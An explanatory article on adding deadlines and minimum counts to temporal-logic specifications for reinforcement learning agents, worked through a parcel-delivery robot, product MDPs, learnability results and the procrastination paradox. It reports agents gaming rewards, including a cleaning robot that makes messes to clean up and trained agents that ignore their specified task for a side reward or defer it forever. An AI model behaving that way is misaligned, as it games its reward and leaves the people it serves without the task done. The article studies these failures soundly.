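# Deadlines and minimum counts in task specifications for reinforcement learning agents

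## What does a deadline or a minimum count add to a task specification?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Deciding what to reward is harder than it sounds. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) repeat the well-known example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for each piece of rubbish it picks up, and so may learn to make a mess and then clean it up. One response is to write the task as a formula in a formal logic, so that each run of the agent either meets the specification or does not.

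Such a formula can contain a deadline ("within k steps") or a minimum count ("at least n items"). It can also have neither and require only that something happen eventually.

### A delivery robot

A robot carries parcels along a corridor from a mail room to a desk, two moves away. At every step it either moves or waits. A move succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. It picks up a new parcel whenever it reaches the mail room and hands the parcel over on reaching the desk. (The numbers are invented.)

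This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The robot has two actions and five states: in the mail room with a parcel (where it starts), in the corridor with a parcel, at the desk handing over the parcel, at the desk without a parcel, and in the corridor without a parcel. The label "delivered" is true only in the handing-over state, so a robot that stays at the desk does not get credit for the same parcel twice.

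An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what has happened so far. "Always move" and "wait three steps, then always move" are both policies. A trace is the sequence of situations in one run, starting at step 0 and, in theory, continuing forever.

Because the wheels slip at random, one policy can produce many different traces. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that its trace meets the specification. If the robot always moves, it reaches the desk by step 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and by step 3 with probability 0.896. An agent that learns from a logical specification looks for the policy with the highest satisfaction probability.

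### The operators

These specifications are usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to state how programs should behave over time. LTL formulas combine labels such as "delivered" using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and four operators about time. The two timed operators at the bottom of the table follow the step-by-step definitions for robots in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

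| Formula | Reading | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | p holds at step i + 1 |
| F p | eventually | p holds at some step from i onwards |
| G p | always | p holds at every step from i onwards |
| q U p | q until p | p holds at some step j from i onwards, and q holds at every step from i up to j − 1 |
| F≤k p | within k steps | p holds at some step from i to i + k |
| G≤k p | throughout the next k steps | p holds at every step from i to i + k |

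A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. Operators can be nested, as in F G up, which means that at some point "up" becomes true and stays true. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses this formula for the task of swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there.

F p is an eventual obligation, and F≤k p is a deadline obligation. When time comes in steps, a deadline is technically only an abbreviation, since F≤2 p means the same as p ∨ X p ∨ X X p. Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues (2017) point out in *Timed Temporal Logics* that when events happen at arbitrary moments on a continuous clock, untimed logics can state the order of events but not the delay between them.

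Their opening example, G(problem → F≤5min repair), requires a repair within five minutes of every problem. This is a response obligation, which has the general form G(request → F≤k answer). Suppose people at the desk can ring for a parcel. Then G(ring → F≤6 delivered) requires the robot to deliver one within six steps of every ring. If two people ring, at steps 3 and 5, a single delivery at step 6 answers both, because the formula doesn't match parcels to rings. A specification that requires a separate parcel for each ring has to use counting.

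A counting obligation requires something to happen at least n times, in total or within a stated window. "At least two deliveries" is F(delivered ∧ X F delivered), which means a delivery at some step and another at a later step. For a window of k steps, count the steps from i to i + k at which "delivered" holds and compare the number with n. Counting within a window is harder to express in logic when time is continuous. The best-known timed logic can state "p happens at least twice in the next time unit" if the formula may use half units, though Bouyer and colleagues recount a conjecture that it could not. For formulas limited to whole numbers, logicians made such counts expressible by adding a separate counting operator for every n.

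### Where the timed logics come from

The best-known logic with time bounds is metric temporal logic (MTL), which Koymans (1990) introduced for real-time systems in *Specifying Real-Time Properties with Metric Temporal Logic*. MTL attaches a time interval to the temporal operators, so a formula can require p between 2 and 4 time units from now. The interval can also be a single instant, such as "exactly 5 units later", but in continuous time no algorithm can then decide, for every formula, whether any behaviour satisfies it. *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality*, by Alur, Feder and Henzinger, makes the question decidable by excluding only single-instant intervals. The resulting logic, metric interval temporal logic (MITL), can require q between 4.9 and 5.1 units after p but cannot require q at exactly 5. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds conditions on measured quantities, which for a robot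 might be battery charge or distance from a wall. In an example from Maler and Ničković's *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, a signal must always stay below 6 in absolute value and, within 600 time units of a trigger, must drop below 1 and remain there for at least 300. Li and colleagues object that STL forces the designer to put a time bound on every operator, even when a subtask's duration doesn't matter, though the grammar in Maler and Ničković's overview does allow intervals with no upper end. For an agent that acts in discrete steps, the ban on exact instants hardly matters, since "exactly 5 steps later" can be written by applying the next-step operator X five times.

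### Safety and liveness

A deadline changes the kind of failure that is possible. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the distinction between safety and liveness properties, which needed different proof techniques. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as a program putting a message into a full buffer. A liveness property states that something must happen, such as a program finishing.

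*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) formally defines both kinds of property. If an infinite trace violates a safety property, there is a definite step by which the violation has occurred and after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For a liveness property, every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it.

F delivered is a liveness property. However long the robot has gone without delivering, it can still satisfy the specification by delivering at the next step, so no finite trace violates it. Only an infinite trace with no delivery does. Adding a deadline, as in F≤6 delivered, makes it a safety property. If step 6 passes without a delivery, the specification has failed, and a later delivery cannot change that.

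"Safety" in this sense has nothing to do with harm. A late parcel violates a safety property, while a robot that never fetches a fire extinguisher may violate only a liveness property.

Many specifications combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "dry U delivered" requires the robot to deliver the parcel and keep it dry until then. The robot can violate this by letting the parcel get wet on the way, which can be detected at a definite step, or by keeping it dry forever without delivering it, which cannot. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property in the large class they study can be split in this way into a safety property and a liveness property.

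F≤6 delivered is also settled as true or false by step 6, whatever happens later. A formula whose truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps is called finitary, and Yang and colleagues show that this class matters a great deal for what an agent can provably learn. A response obligation with a deadline is a safety property but is not finitary. A single ring not answered in time violates it, but answering every ring so far never guarantees that it will be satisfied, because somebody may always ring again.

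### Four versions of one task

The robot's task can now take four forms:

- Eventual: F delivered. Hand over a parcel at some time.
- Deadline: F≤6 delivered. Hand over a parcel by step 6.
- Count: hand over at least three parcels, at any time.
- Count with deadline: hand over at least three parcels by step 12.

Suppose an observer has watched three runs up to step 12. In the brisk run, the robot never slips or waits, and it delivers parcels at steps 2, 6 and 10. In the one-parcel run, it delivers at step 2 and then stays at the desk. In the idle run, it stays in the mail room throughout. The number in brackets is the step at which the verdict becomes final.

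| Run | Eventual | Deadline | Count | Count with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | holds (2) | holds (2) | holds (10) | holds (10) |
| One-parcel | holds (2) | holds (2) | open | fails (11) |
| Idle | open | fails (6) | open | fails (10) |

Neither run that falls short of three parcels ever fails the plain count. Adding a number to an eventual obligation leaves it a liveness property, so the idle robot violates neither "at least one" nor "at least three". If it sets off after step 12 and delivers at steps 14, 18 and 22, both its open entries change to "holds", but its two failures remain. The one-parcel run shows the effect of the count. The robot beats the single deadline by four steps and then does nothing more, so it fails only the version that combines the count with a deadline.

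Both failures of the count with deadline come before its deadline, step 12. The idle run fails at step 10 because only steps 11 and 12 remain, and a delivery at each would make only two of the required three. This verdict follows from the formula alone. Someone who also knows the corridor could tell much earlier that the idle robot would fail. The third delivery takes ten successful moves, and a robot that has waited three times can make at most nine by step 12.

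The "open" entries exist because LTL is defined over infinite traces. Li and colleagues use a variant defined over finite traces, which they call truncated linear temporal logic. In it, a condition marked "eventually" has to come true before the run ends, so the idle robot would fail if the run stopped at step 12. The length of the run in effect becomes a deadline, whether or not the designer thought of it as one.

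The same difference appears in the probability that a policy satisfies each specification. A robot that always moves and one that waits three steps before always moving both satisfy the eventual version and the plain count with probability 1, since wheels that slip one time in five cannot delay a robot forever. On the deadline version, the probability is 0.998 for the robot that always moves and 0.896 for the one that waits. For three parcels by step 12, the probabilities are about 0.56 and 0.

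## Why can an agent put off an eventual obligation for ever?

In the eventual version of the delivery task, a robot that waits three million steps before setting off does as well as one that sets off immediately, but a robot that waits for ever satisfies F delivered with probability 0. An agent may wait for ever because it has no reason to prefer an early delivery to a late one, because it earns more reward by doing something else, or because it relies on its later self to make the delivery.

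### Waiting costs nothing

An agent that maximises only the probability of satisfying its specification ranks a delivery at step 5 and a delivery at step 5 million equally, because both make F delivered ("eventually delivered") true.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms choose actions by estimating a value for each one. Here, an action's value is the highest satisfaction probability the robot can still reach after taking it. Moving from the mail room has a value of 1, because the robot can still deliver whether or not its wheels slip (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1). Waiting also has a value of 1, because the robot stays in the same place and can still deliver with probability 1. An agent that always takes an action with the highest value may therefore wait at every step and never deliver, which is the worst possible result, even though each choice is optimal by this measure.

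Randomness doesn't remove the problem. A robot that decides to move with probability one in a million at each step in the mail room eventually delivers with probability 1, but it spends an average of 1.25 million steps there first.

The tie between acting now and waiting depends on the environment as well as the formula. If the robot had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down for good at every step, waiting 100 steps would multiply its probability of delivering by about 0.905, so an agent maximising satisfaction probability would set off at once. Where nothing can go permanently wrong, the agent has no such reason to hurry. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues deliberately work in that setting in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents learn over one unbroken lifetime in environments where every state is reachable from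 every other, so an agent can always correct an early mistake. The paper considers only specifications that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. It uses the long-run average reward instead of a discounted total, and a million idle steps at the start leave that average unchanged.

Some training rewards also ignore how long the agent takes. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2025) uses eventual discounting, which rewards each visit to the goal and shrinks the reward according to the number of visits so far. With a factor of 0.9, the rewards for the first three deliveries are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, whenever they happen. If the factor is chosen well, a policy that maximises the total reward comes close to the highest possible probability of satisfying the specification. Ordinary discounting, which shrinks a reward with every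 step that passes, does favour early delivery, but it has other problems.

### Waiting pays

Suppose now that the robot earns 1 for every step it spends at a depot. A delivery trip takes two steps, one out and one back, and earns nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, the wheels no longer slip. The specification is G F delivered, which means that at every step there is another delivery still to come, so the robot must deliver infinitely often. The designer also wants the highest average payoff per step over the long run.

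If the robot delivers every g steps, it earns a reward of 1 on g − 2 of those steps, so its average reward per step is (g − 2)/g. That comes to 0.5 for a gap of 4, 0.8 for a gap of 10, 0.98 for 100 and 0.998 for 1,000. No fixed gap is best, because a gap of g + 1 always gives a higher average than a gap of g. A robot that never delivers earns an average of exactly 1, but it violates the specification.

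The robot can nevertheless reach an average of 1 and keep delivering. It stays at the depot for one step after its first trip, two steps after its second, three after its third, and so on. After n trips and the stays that follow them, it has spent 2n steps on the road and n(n + 1)/2 at the depot, so the share of time on the road is 4/(n + 5). That is about 3.8% after 100 trips and 0.4% after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. The deliveries never stop, but they become rarer. Any robot with an average of 1 has to behave in roughly this way, because a robot that delivers at least once every g steps cannot average more than (g − 2)/g.

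This policy needs unlimited memory, because the robot has to count the steps of its current stay and compare them with the number of trips it has made. Suppose instead that the robot has only m memory settings and never acts at random. If it stays at the depot for more than m steps, some setting must occur twice during that stay. The robot then repeats what it did the first time and never leaves. Such a robot therefore either delivers at bounded intervals or eventually stops delivering.

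*Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) proves the general result for MDPs. It combines a long-run average payoff with a family of conditions on infinite runs that includes the Büchi objective, which requires a run to visit some state infinitely often. The optimal policy uses a counter to switch between two memoryless policies, whose choices depend only on the current state. At the depot these would be "stay" and "deliver". In general the counter has no upper bound.

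Chatterjee and colleagues also show that either some memoryless policy reaches the exact optimum or the agent needs infinite memory to do so, and they give an efficient procedure for telling which. In the depot, the robot needs infinite memory. If it also earned 1 for every step on the road, shuttling back and forth nonstop would be optimal and need no memory.

A bounded counter is enough if the designer accepts slightly less than the optimum. At the depot, a gap of 2/ε steps between deliveries brings the average within ε of 1, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows a delivery every 200 steps and a tolerance of 0.0001 allows one every 20,000. The tolerance sets the delay, although a designer who picks it is probably thinking about reward rather than the delay.

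Randomness can replace the counter. Suppose the robot leaves the depot with probability p at each step. It then delivers infinitely often with probability 1 and earns an average of (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is about 0.98 for p = 0.01. Again no p is best, because a smaller positive p always earns more, but at p = 0 the robot never delivers. *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-Dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (Chatterjee, Randour and Raskin, 2012) proves a general version for games in which an opponent controls some of the moves. With a single average payoff, randomised memoryless strategies are as powerful as deterministic ones with finite memory, except that their guarantee holds for almost every run instead of every run.

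The randomised robot is worse at meeting deadlines. With p = 0.01, about one stay in 150 lasts at least 500 steps, and over an endless run some stay will exceed any given limit. A robot with a counter that leaves after 98 steps at the depot never stays longer than that, although its average is almost the same.

Sometimes no best policy exists, even with unlimited memory. In an example from *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent can either tap a whole reservoir or pay to maintain it for one more step. Waiting another step before tapping always has a positive expected value, so an agent that believes it has infinite time keeps paying for upkeep and never taps the reservoir. Unlike the depot robot, it earns nothing while it delays.

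### Agents that neglect the specification in training

Shah and colleagues trained agents in much the same position as the depot robot. Their agents had to satisfy an LTL formula and also collected a separate, unrelated reward. The training objective was the separate reward plus λ times the reward for satisfying the formula, where λ is a weight that the designer sets.

In the simplest of the three environments, a point moves around a plane. It must repeatedly visit a red, a yellow and a green region and never enter a blue one. Small purple patches give a reward of 1 per visit. The agent earns the reward for the formula only after completing a whole round of the red, yellow and green regions, which it must first do by accident, whereas the purple patches give their reward immediately. In the second environment, a simulated robot must keep visiting four coloured zones among hazards that carry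 a small penalty. In the third, it must keep pressing two buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, and bonus regions give a small reward.

The baseline method rewarded only completed rounds. The table gives the average number of completed rounds per run.

| Training method | Plane | Zones | Buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with the separate reward | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Baseline, without the separate reward | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
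| Cycle experience replay, with the separate reward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The baseline agents in the first row ignored the formula completely, even though Shah and colleagues had picked the best λ they could find for each method. These agents collected 103.4 in separate reward on the plane and 118.8 with the buttons, against 45.3 and 30.4 for the agents trained with cycle experience replay. The baseline's rewards varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 143.2 for the buttons.

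Competition between the two rewards explains only part of this. Without the separate reward, the baseline agents completed some rounds on the plane and with the buttons, but still none in the zones, where the reward was too rare to learn from. An agent that never completes a round in any recorded run may be putting the task off or may never have found out how to do it, and the counts would be the same in both cases.

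Cycle experience replay rewards the agent for partly completing a round. After each run, the algorithm considers all the routes through the formula's stages that would complete a round and picks the one on which the agent got furthest. If that route has three stages and the agent reached red and then green, the agent receives a reward of one third for each. Each stage is rewarded only once per round, so the agent cannot get more reward by repeatedly entering and leaving the red region.

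With partial credit, the results still depended on the weight λ. On the plane with λ = 100, agents trained this way completed no rounds and collected 62.7 in separate reward. They completed 2.0 rounds and collected 37.2 with λ = 300, and completed 2.1 rounds and collected 34.3 with λ = 400.

Shah and colleagues prove that when the weight λ is large enough, any best policy for the combined objective also gets the highest possible reward for the formula, provided that a clear gap separates that reward from the next best. This guarantee would not help at the depot, because the combined objective has no best policy there, whatever the weight. Every robot that leaves with some probability above zero delivers infinitely often, and eventual discounting gives all of them the same reward for it. Among these robots, the less often one leaves, the more it earns at the depot.

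Training runs are finite, so a robot that hardly ever leaves would finish most of them without a delivery. The limited length of a run therefore gives the agent some incentive not to put off the delivery, an incentive that the formula does not provide.

### Counting on a later self

An agent can also put a task off for ever even though it gains nothing by waiting and fully expects the task to get done. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how this can happen. It is a short note for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the mathematics of agents that reason about their own successors. The note presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, and MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists it among the results of a workshop held that December.

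In the story behind the name, somebody must press a button at least once, at any time. There is one agent for each step 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one can think of them as the same machine at different times. Agent n reasons in a formal theory Tₙ that includes ordinary arithmetic. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Each agent also trusts the next one, meaning that Tₙ proves that everything provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true.

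1. Agent n + 1 will either press the button or not.
2. If it presses, a later agent than me has pressed the button.
3. If it doesn't press, then by the rule it has proved that some agent after it will. What it proves is true, so some agent after it will press.
4. In both cases a later agent presses, so I can leave the button alone.

Every agent can follow these steps, so no agent ever presses the button. Each theory has therefore proved a false statement, that a later agent will press it.

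Such theories need not contradict themselves. Tₙ proves that some later agent presses the button, but not which one. Checking any finite number of later agents and finding that none of them presses it doesn't contradict this, because an agent after those might. For the same reason, no finite trace violates F delivered. The theorem in Yudkowsky's note is about models, the mathematical structures in which a theory's statements are all true. If there is an infinite series of such theories, each proving the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. These contain the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … and also extra "numbers" larger than all of them. In such a model an agent does press the button, but the number of its step is one of the extra ones, which can't be reached by counting up from 0.

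*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an opposite difficulty alongside the paradox. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning turn out to be inconsistent, a problem logicians call the Löbian obstacle. Agents that trust their future selves without such a reason tend to be consistent, but they prove false things and put tasks off for ever. The results so far cover only limited decision procedures, such as agents that settle for any outcome that meets a threshold of acceptability. The button rule is of this type. It treats a press now and a press in a million years as equally good, while an agent that valued an earlier press even slightly more would have a reason to press now.

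One repair is to weaken the trust between agents' theories. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) builds a series of theories that prove nothing false, each proving only that the next is free of contradictions. Step 3 of the argument then fails, because a theory without contradictions can still wrongly prove that somebody will eventually press the button. The weaker trust is enough for a claim with a deadline, as long as a computation can settle each agent's action. If the next agent's theory proved that somebody would press within six steps and nobody did, checking those six steps would give a proof of the opposite in the same theory, so the theory would contradict itself.

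Something similar can happen to agents that learn by trial and error instead of proving theorems. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the value of waiting from the estimated value of the best action at the next step. In effect, it assumes that the agent will act well later. Suppose there is no discounting and the robot's estimates for moving and waiting both start at 1, the value of a delivery. If the robot waits, it updates the value of waiting to the best estimate at the next step, which is still 1. It can go on waiting for ever without getting any evidence against its estimate.

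The agent in the paradox reasons as if it had infinite time because its specification has no last step. A learner does the same if its estimates don't include an end to the task. This can happen even though every real agent has finite time, such as a robot whose battery will eventually die.

### What a last permitted step changes

Suppose that somebody must press the button by step 6. Agent 6 knows that any later press will be too late, so it presses. Agent 5 can work this out and leaves the button to agent 6. Agent 4 can work out what agents 5 and 6 will do, and so on back to agent 0. Agents 0 to 5 still put the task off, but this time they are right that somebody will do it.

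The chain of trust behind this reasoning also ends, because there are only seven agents and agent 6 doesn't need to trust any other. The other six can use a series of theories in which each is a little stronger than the next and proves the next one sound. Logicians know how to build a finite series of this kind in which no theory proves anything false.

Here backward reasoning leads to a press at the last permitted step. Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, find a similar tendency to delay costly work under a fixed time limit. The delivery robot has a reason to start earlier, because its wheels may slip. If it is still in the mail room at step 4 with a deadline at step 6, it delivers in time with probability 0.64 if it moves from then on and 0 if it waits one more step. At step 3 the probabilities are 0.896 for moving and 0.64 for waiting. The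 same calculation for step 0 gives 0.998 for moving and 0.993 for waiting once. The difference at the start is small, but in the mail room moving beats waiting at every step up to step 4. From step 5 on, the robot can no longer deliver in time, so moving and waiting tie again.

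## How does a deadline turn delay into a failure the agent can learn from?

A missed deadline is final, but the agent can learn from it only if its observations reflect the deadline. The mail room looks the same at step 1 as at step 5, so the agent's state must include the time left. The reward must also depend on whether the parcel arrived in time. Designers meet both requirements by adding a small memory to the state.

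### A countdown

An automaton is a simple machine that holds one of a fixed set of memory values and updates it at every step by fixed rules. An automaton for F≤6 delivered starts at 6. At each later step it applies these rules:

1. If "delivered" is true, the memory changes to "done".
2. Otherwise it goes down by 1.
3. If it reaches 0, it changes to "failed".

Once the memory becomes "done" or "failed", it never changes. In the idle run from the first section, the memory counts down from 6 to 1 and becomes "failed" at step 6. In the brisk run, it counts down from 6 to 5 and becomes "done" at step 2. A deadline of k steps needs k + 2 memory values, so the robot's 6-step deadline needs 8.

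An automaton for plain F delivered needs only two states, "waiting" and "done", and has no "failed" state. It stays in "waiting" until the robot delivers, however long that takes, so delay alone never worsens the robot's state.

### The product MDP

So that the agent can learn from the countdown, the designer combines it with the environment into a product MDP, in which every state is a pair such as "in the mail room with a parcel, 4 steps left". The robot has five states and the countdown has eight values, which makes 40 pairs, but only 21 can occur. For example, the robot cannot be handing over a parcel with 3 steps left, because handing it over changes the countdown to "done". The actions and the slipping wheels work as before.

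The reward is 1 when the memory changes to "done" and 0 at every other step, and the run ends once the memory is "done" or "failed". A policy's average reward per run then equals its probability of meeting the deadline, so any standard algorithm that maximises reward also maximises that probability. Giving a reward of −1 for "failed" and 0 at every other step would rank the policies in the same way, since every run ends in "done" or "failed".

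A deadline fixes the Q-learning problem from the previous section, where the robot never got evidence against its optimistic estimate for waiting. Suppose again that all estimates start at 1, that the robot waits whenever waiting ties with moving, and that each update completely replaces the old estimate.

- In the first run, the robot waits six times. The last wait, with one step left, leads to "failed", so the estimate for waiting at that point drops to 0.
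- In the second run, it tries moving with one step left. That also fails, because the desk is two moves away, and this estimate drops to 0 too.
- In the third run, it waits with two steps left and lands in a state where the best estimate is now 0. The estimate for waiting with two steps left drops to 0 as well.

From the fourth run on, the robot moves when it has two steps left. The correction starts at the deadline and works backwards. If the updates are smaller, so that they average over the slips, and the robot tries both actions enough times, the estimates settle at the true probabilities. In the corridor with two steps left, for example, these are 0.96 for moving and 0.8 for waiting.

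The best action can also depend on the time left. Suppose the mail room has a chute that gets the parcel to the desk in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise destroys it, and the deadline is step 2. With two steps left, the robot should move. If its wheels slip, it should then use the chute, since it can no longer drive to the desk in time. This policy delivers with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74. A robot that cannot see the countdown has to follow the same policy in the mail room whether one or two steps remain. Its best policy is never to use the chute, which delivers with probability 0.64.

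### Rings that overlap

A response obligation such as G(ring → F≤6 delivered) needs a very similar automaton. The memory is "idle" while no ring is waiting. A ring sets it to 6 and starts the countdown, unless the robot delivers at that same step. A delivery sets it back to "idle". Another ring during the countdown does not affect it, because one delivery answers every ring so far, and a delivery in time for the oldest ring is in time for the rest. The automaton again has k + 2 values: "idle", the numbers from k down to 1, and "failed".

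If every ring needs its own parcel, the automaton has to keep a countdown for each waiting ring. With at most one ring per step, up to six rings can be waiting, all with different countdowns. Any combination of the numbers 1 to 6 can occur, so the automaton needs 2⁶ = 64 values, plus one for "failed". No automaton can work with fewer. For example, deliveries 3 and 5 steps from now are in time for two rings due in 3 and 5 steps, but too late for two rings due in 2 and 5 steps, so these two situations need different values. The same argument works for any two different combinations.

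| Obligation | Memory values | k = 6 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Deadline | k + 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Response, one delivery answers all rings | k + 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Response, one delivery per ring | 2ᵏ + 1 | 65 | about 1.07 billion |

An algorithm that keeps a separate estimate for every state could not handle the last row at k = 30. A neural network can take the list of countdowns, which has at most 30 entries, as input, but it still has to learn how to use them.

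### What an agent can learn in a limited number of steps

A deadline also makes possible a guarantee that no algorithm can give for F delivered. The designer picks a tolerance ε and an error rate δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. It must do this in every environment, using a number of samples (each one action and its outcome) that grows at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can give this guarantee for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary.

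The example has a start, a goal and a trap. The agent has two actions at the start. The good action leads to the goal with probability p, and the bad action leads to the trap with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays at the start. The agent does not know which action is which, and its task is F goal (eventually reach the goal). An agent that knew the good action could repeat it until it worked, so the best satisfaction probability is 1 for any p > 0. An agent that never left the start during training can only guess which action is good.

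The probability of leaving the start at least once in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For 1,000 tries, this is 63% if p = 0.001 and 0.1% if p = 0.000001. Yang and colleagues derive that the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. With δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples for p = 0.1, 1,609 for p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million for p = 0.000001. Since the agent doesn't know p, no fixed number of samples is guaranteed to be enough.

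With a deadline of six steps, the best policy reaches the goal in time with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁶. For example, a designer might set the tolerance ε = 0.01 and the failure probability δ = 0.1. If p is below about 0.0017, even the best policy succeeds less than 1% of the time, so every policy is within the tolerance, including one based on a wrong guess. If p is larger, 1,375 samples are enough to leave the start at least once with probability 0.9, and a single exit reveals which action is good. So 1,375 samples are enough for any p.

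A deadline limits how much a rare event can matter. Without one, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per step is bound to happen eventually, and a policy's success can depend entirely on something that never occurred in training. To prove that every finitary formula is learnable, Yang and colleagues build a product MDP with rewards, much like the robot's, and apply a known result for tasks of fixed length.

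As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001 in experiments on the two-action example, several published Q-learning methods for LTL needed far more samples to find a near-optimal policy in 90% of training runs.

The theorem covers the worst case over all environments, but a designer often knows something about the one at hand. Yang and colleagues point to an algorithm that gives the guarantee for any LTL formula if the designer can state the smallest transition probability, which would be easy for the corridor robot. Even a finitary formula can be infeasible to learn in practice. The number of samples may depend on the formula in any way, so a formula with a deadline of a billion steps still counts as learnable.

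### Always answering in time

The obligation "always answer within six steps" contains a deadline but is not finitary, so the guarantee does not extend to it. In the two-action example, the safety formula "never enter the trap" is just as hard to learn as "eventually reach the goal", because an agent that has never left the start cannot tell which action leads to the trap. In the ring task, an agent may answer every ring in training with a policy that has a one-in-a-million chance per step of getting the robot stuck. Over an infinite run, the robot will get stuck and leave a ring unanswered.

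In the corridor, this obligation also fails to distinguish a careful robot from an idle one by satisfaction probability if people keep ringing at random moments forever, because every policy then has probability 0 of answering all the rings in time. Suppose the robot always has time between rings to fetch a parcel and wait with it one move from the desk. It then misses a deadline only if its wheels slip six times in a row, which has probability 0.2⁶ = 0.000064. It has a 99.4% chance of answering 100 rings in time, but only a 53% chance of answering 10,000, and the chance approaches 0 as the number of rings grows.

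A time limit on the outer "always" solves both problems. G≤100(ring → F≤6 delivered) covers only rings up to step 100, so the verdict is final by step 106. The formula is therefore finitary, and the careful robot scores much better than the idle one. The agent then needs a second clock, which counts the steps of the whole mission, to track when its obligations end.

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) gives the example of a drone on a two-hour mission that must recharge at least once in every 15-minute window. The formula is G[0,105] F[0,15], applied to being at a charging station. The outer limit is 105 minutes because the last window starts 15 minutes before the mission ends.

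### Storing the recent past

Before researchers working with STL used countdowns, they used a kind of memory that required many more states. Venkataraman and colleagues describe a method that Aksaray and others published in 2016, in which the agent's state consists of the last τ states of the environment, with τ long enough to check the inner, timed part of the formula. An environment with m states then becomes one with m^τ states. The delivery robot, with its 5 states and a window of 7, would have 5⁷ = 78,125 states. For a deadline of 30 steps, it would have about 5 × 10²¹.

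Most of this history is irrelevant, since the order in which a drone visited places doesn't matter for its battery. Venkataraman and colleagues replace the history with one number, called a flag, for each timed part of the formula. The drone's flag is set to 1 when the drone recharges and falls in equal steps to 0 as the window runs out. It works like the countdown above, except that it restarts on an answer rather than a request. A flag can take τ values, so the delivery robot would need 5 × 7 = 35 states instead of 78,125.

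The flags have two drawbacks. They work only for formulas with at most two layers of temporal operators, like the drone's, and the reward is an approximation. The drone's success depends on its worst window, but Q-learning maximises a sum over steps, so the method replaces the minimum over all windows with a sum of exponentials, which is more accurate when the constant β is large. Venkataraman and colleagues prove that the resulting policy loses at most log(T − τ + 2)/β in satisfaction probability, where T is the length of the mission. For T = 100, τ = 7 and β = 50, this is about 0.09.

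Li and colleagues object that STL demands time bounds even where nobody needs them. This is a serious problem for methods that store the history, because every extra step multiplies the number of states by m. With a countdown, an extra step adds one memory value, and an operator without a time limit needs no clock. The objection still holds for several learning methods. The flags, for example, need a finite bound on every operator, so a designer with no deadline in mind has to invent one.

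### Clocks inside the automaton

Two constructions from 2026 translate a timed formula into an automaton with a clock. Wang and colleagues start from formulas in MITL and build a limit-deterministic automaton, whose next memory value may be left open early in a run but is always determined after some point. In their example, the agent must visit place a within one time window and place b within a later one. The automaton tracks the visit to a, then the visit to b, and moves to a permanent failure state if either comes late. An early visit also counts as a failure. The agent earns 100 when the automaton reaches an accepting value and nothing after a failure.

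Three simulations tested this. On a 5 × 5 grid, where one move in five went sideways, the agent had to reach location a between steps 5 and 10 and location b between steps 15 and 20. It learned to do so, and it still met both windows when each move carried a penalty of 5. On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent also received a wrong reading of its position one time in ten, and the windows were steps 10 to 15 and 25 to 30. It succeeded in about 90% of trials. In an office with a printer room, the robot had to collect documents at or after step 5 and deliver them at or after step 10. This last task has no deadline, because both intervals are open-ended.

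Wang and colleagues write that every run of the learned policy meets the time limits "by construction", but their own figure is 90%. The automaton reliably detects a missed window, but it cannot stop the robot from slipping. The experiments also test less than the formulas require. Under the usual definition, □◇[5,10] a means that the agent must visit a between 5 and 10 steps after every step, so it must keep returning. The experiments used fixed windows counted from the start of the run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their automaton's single global clock limits tasks with independent or overlapping windows. A robot that must answer rings at unpredictable times needs a clock that restarts.

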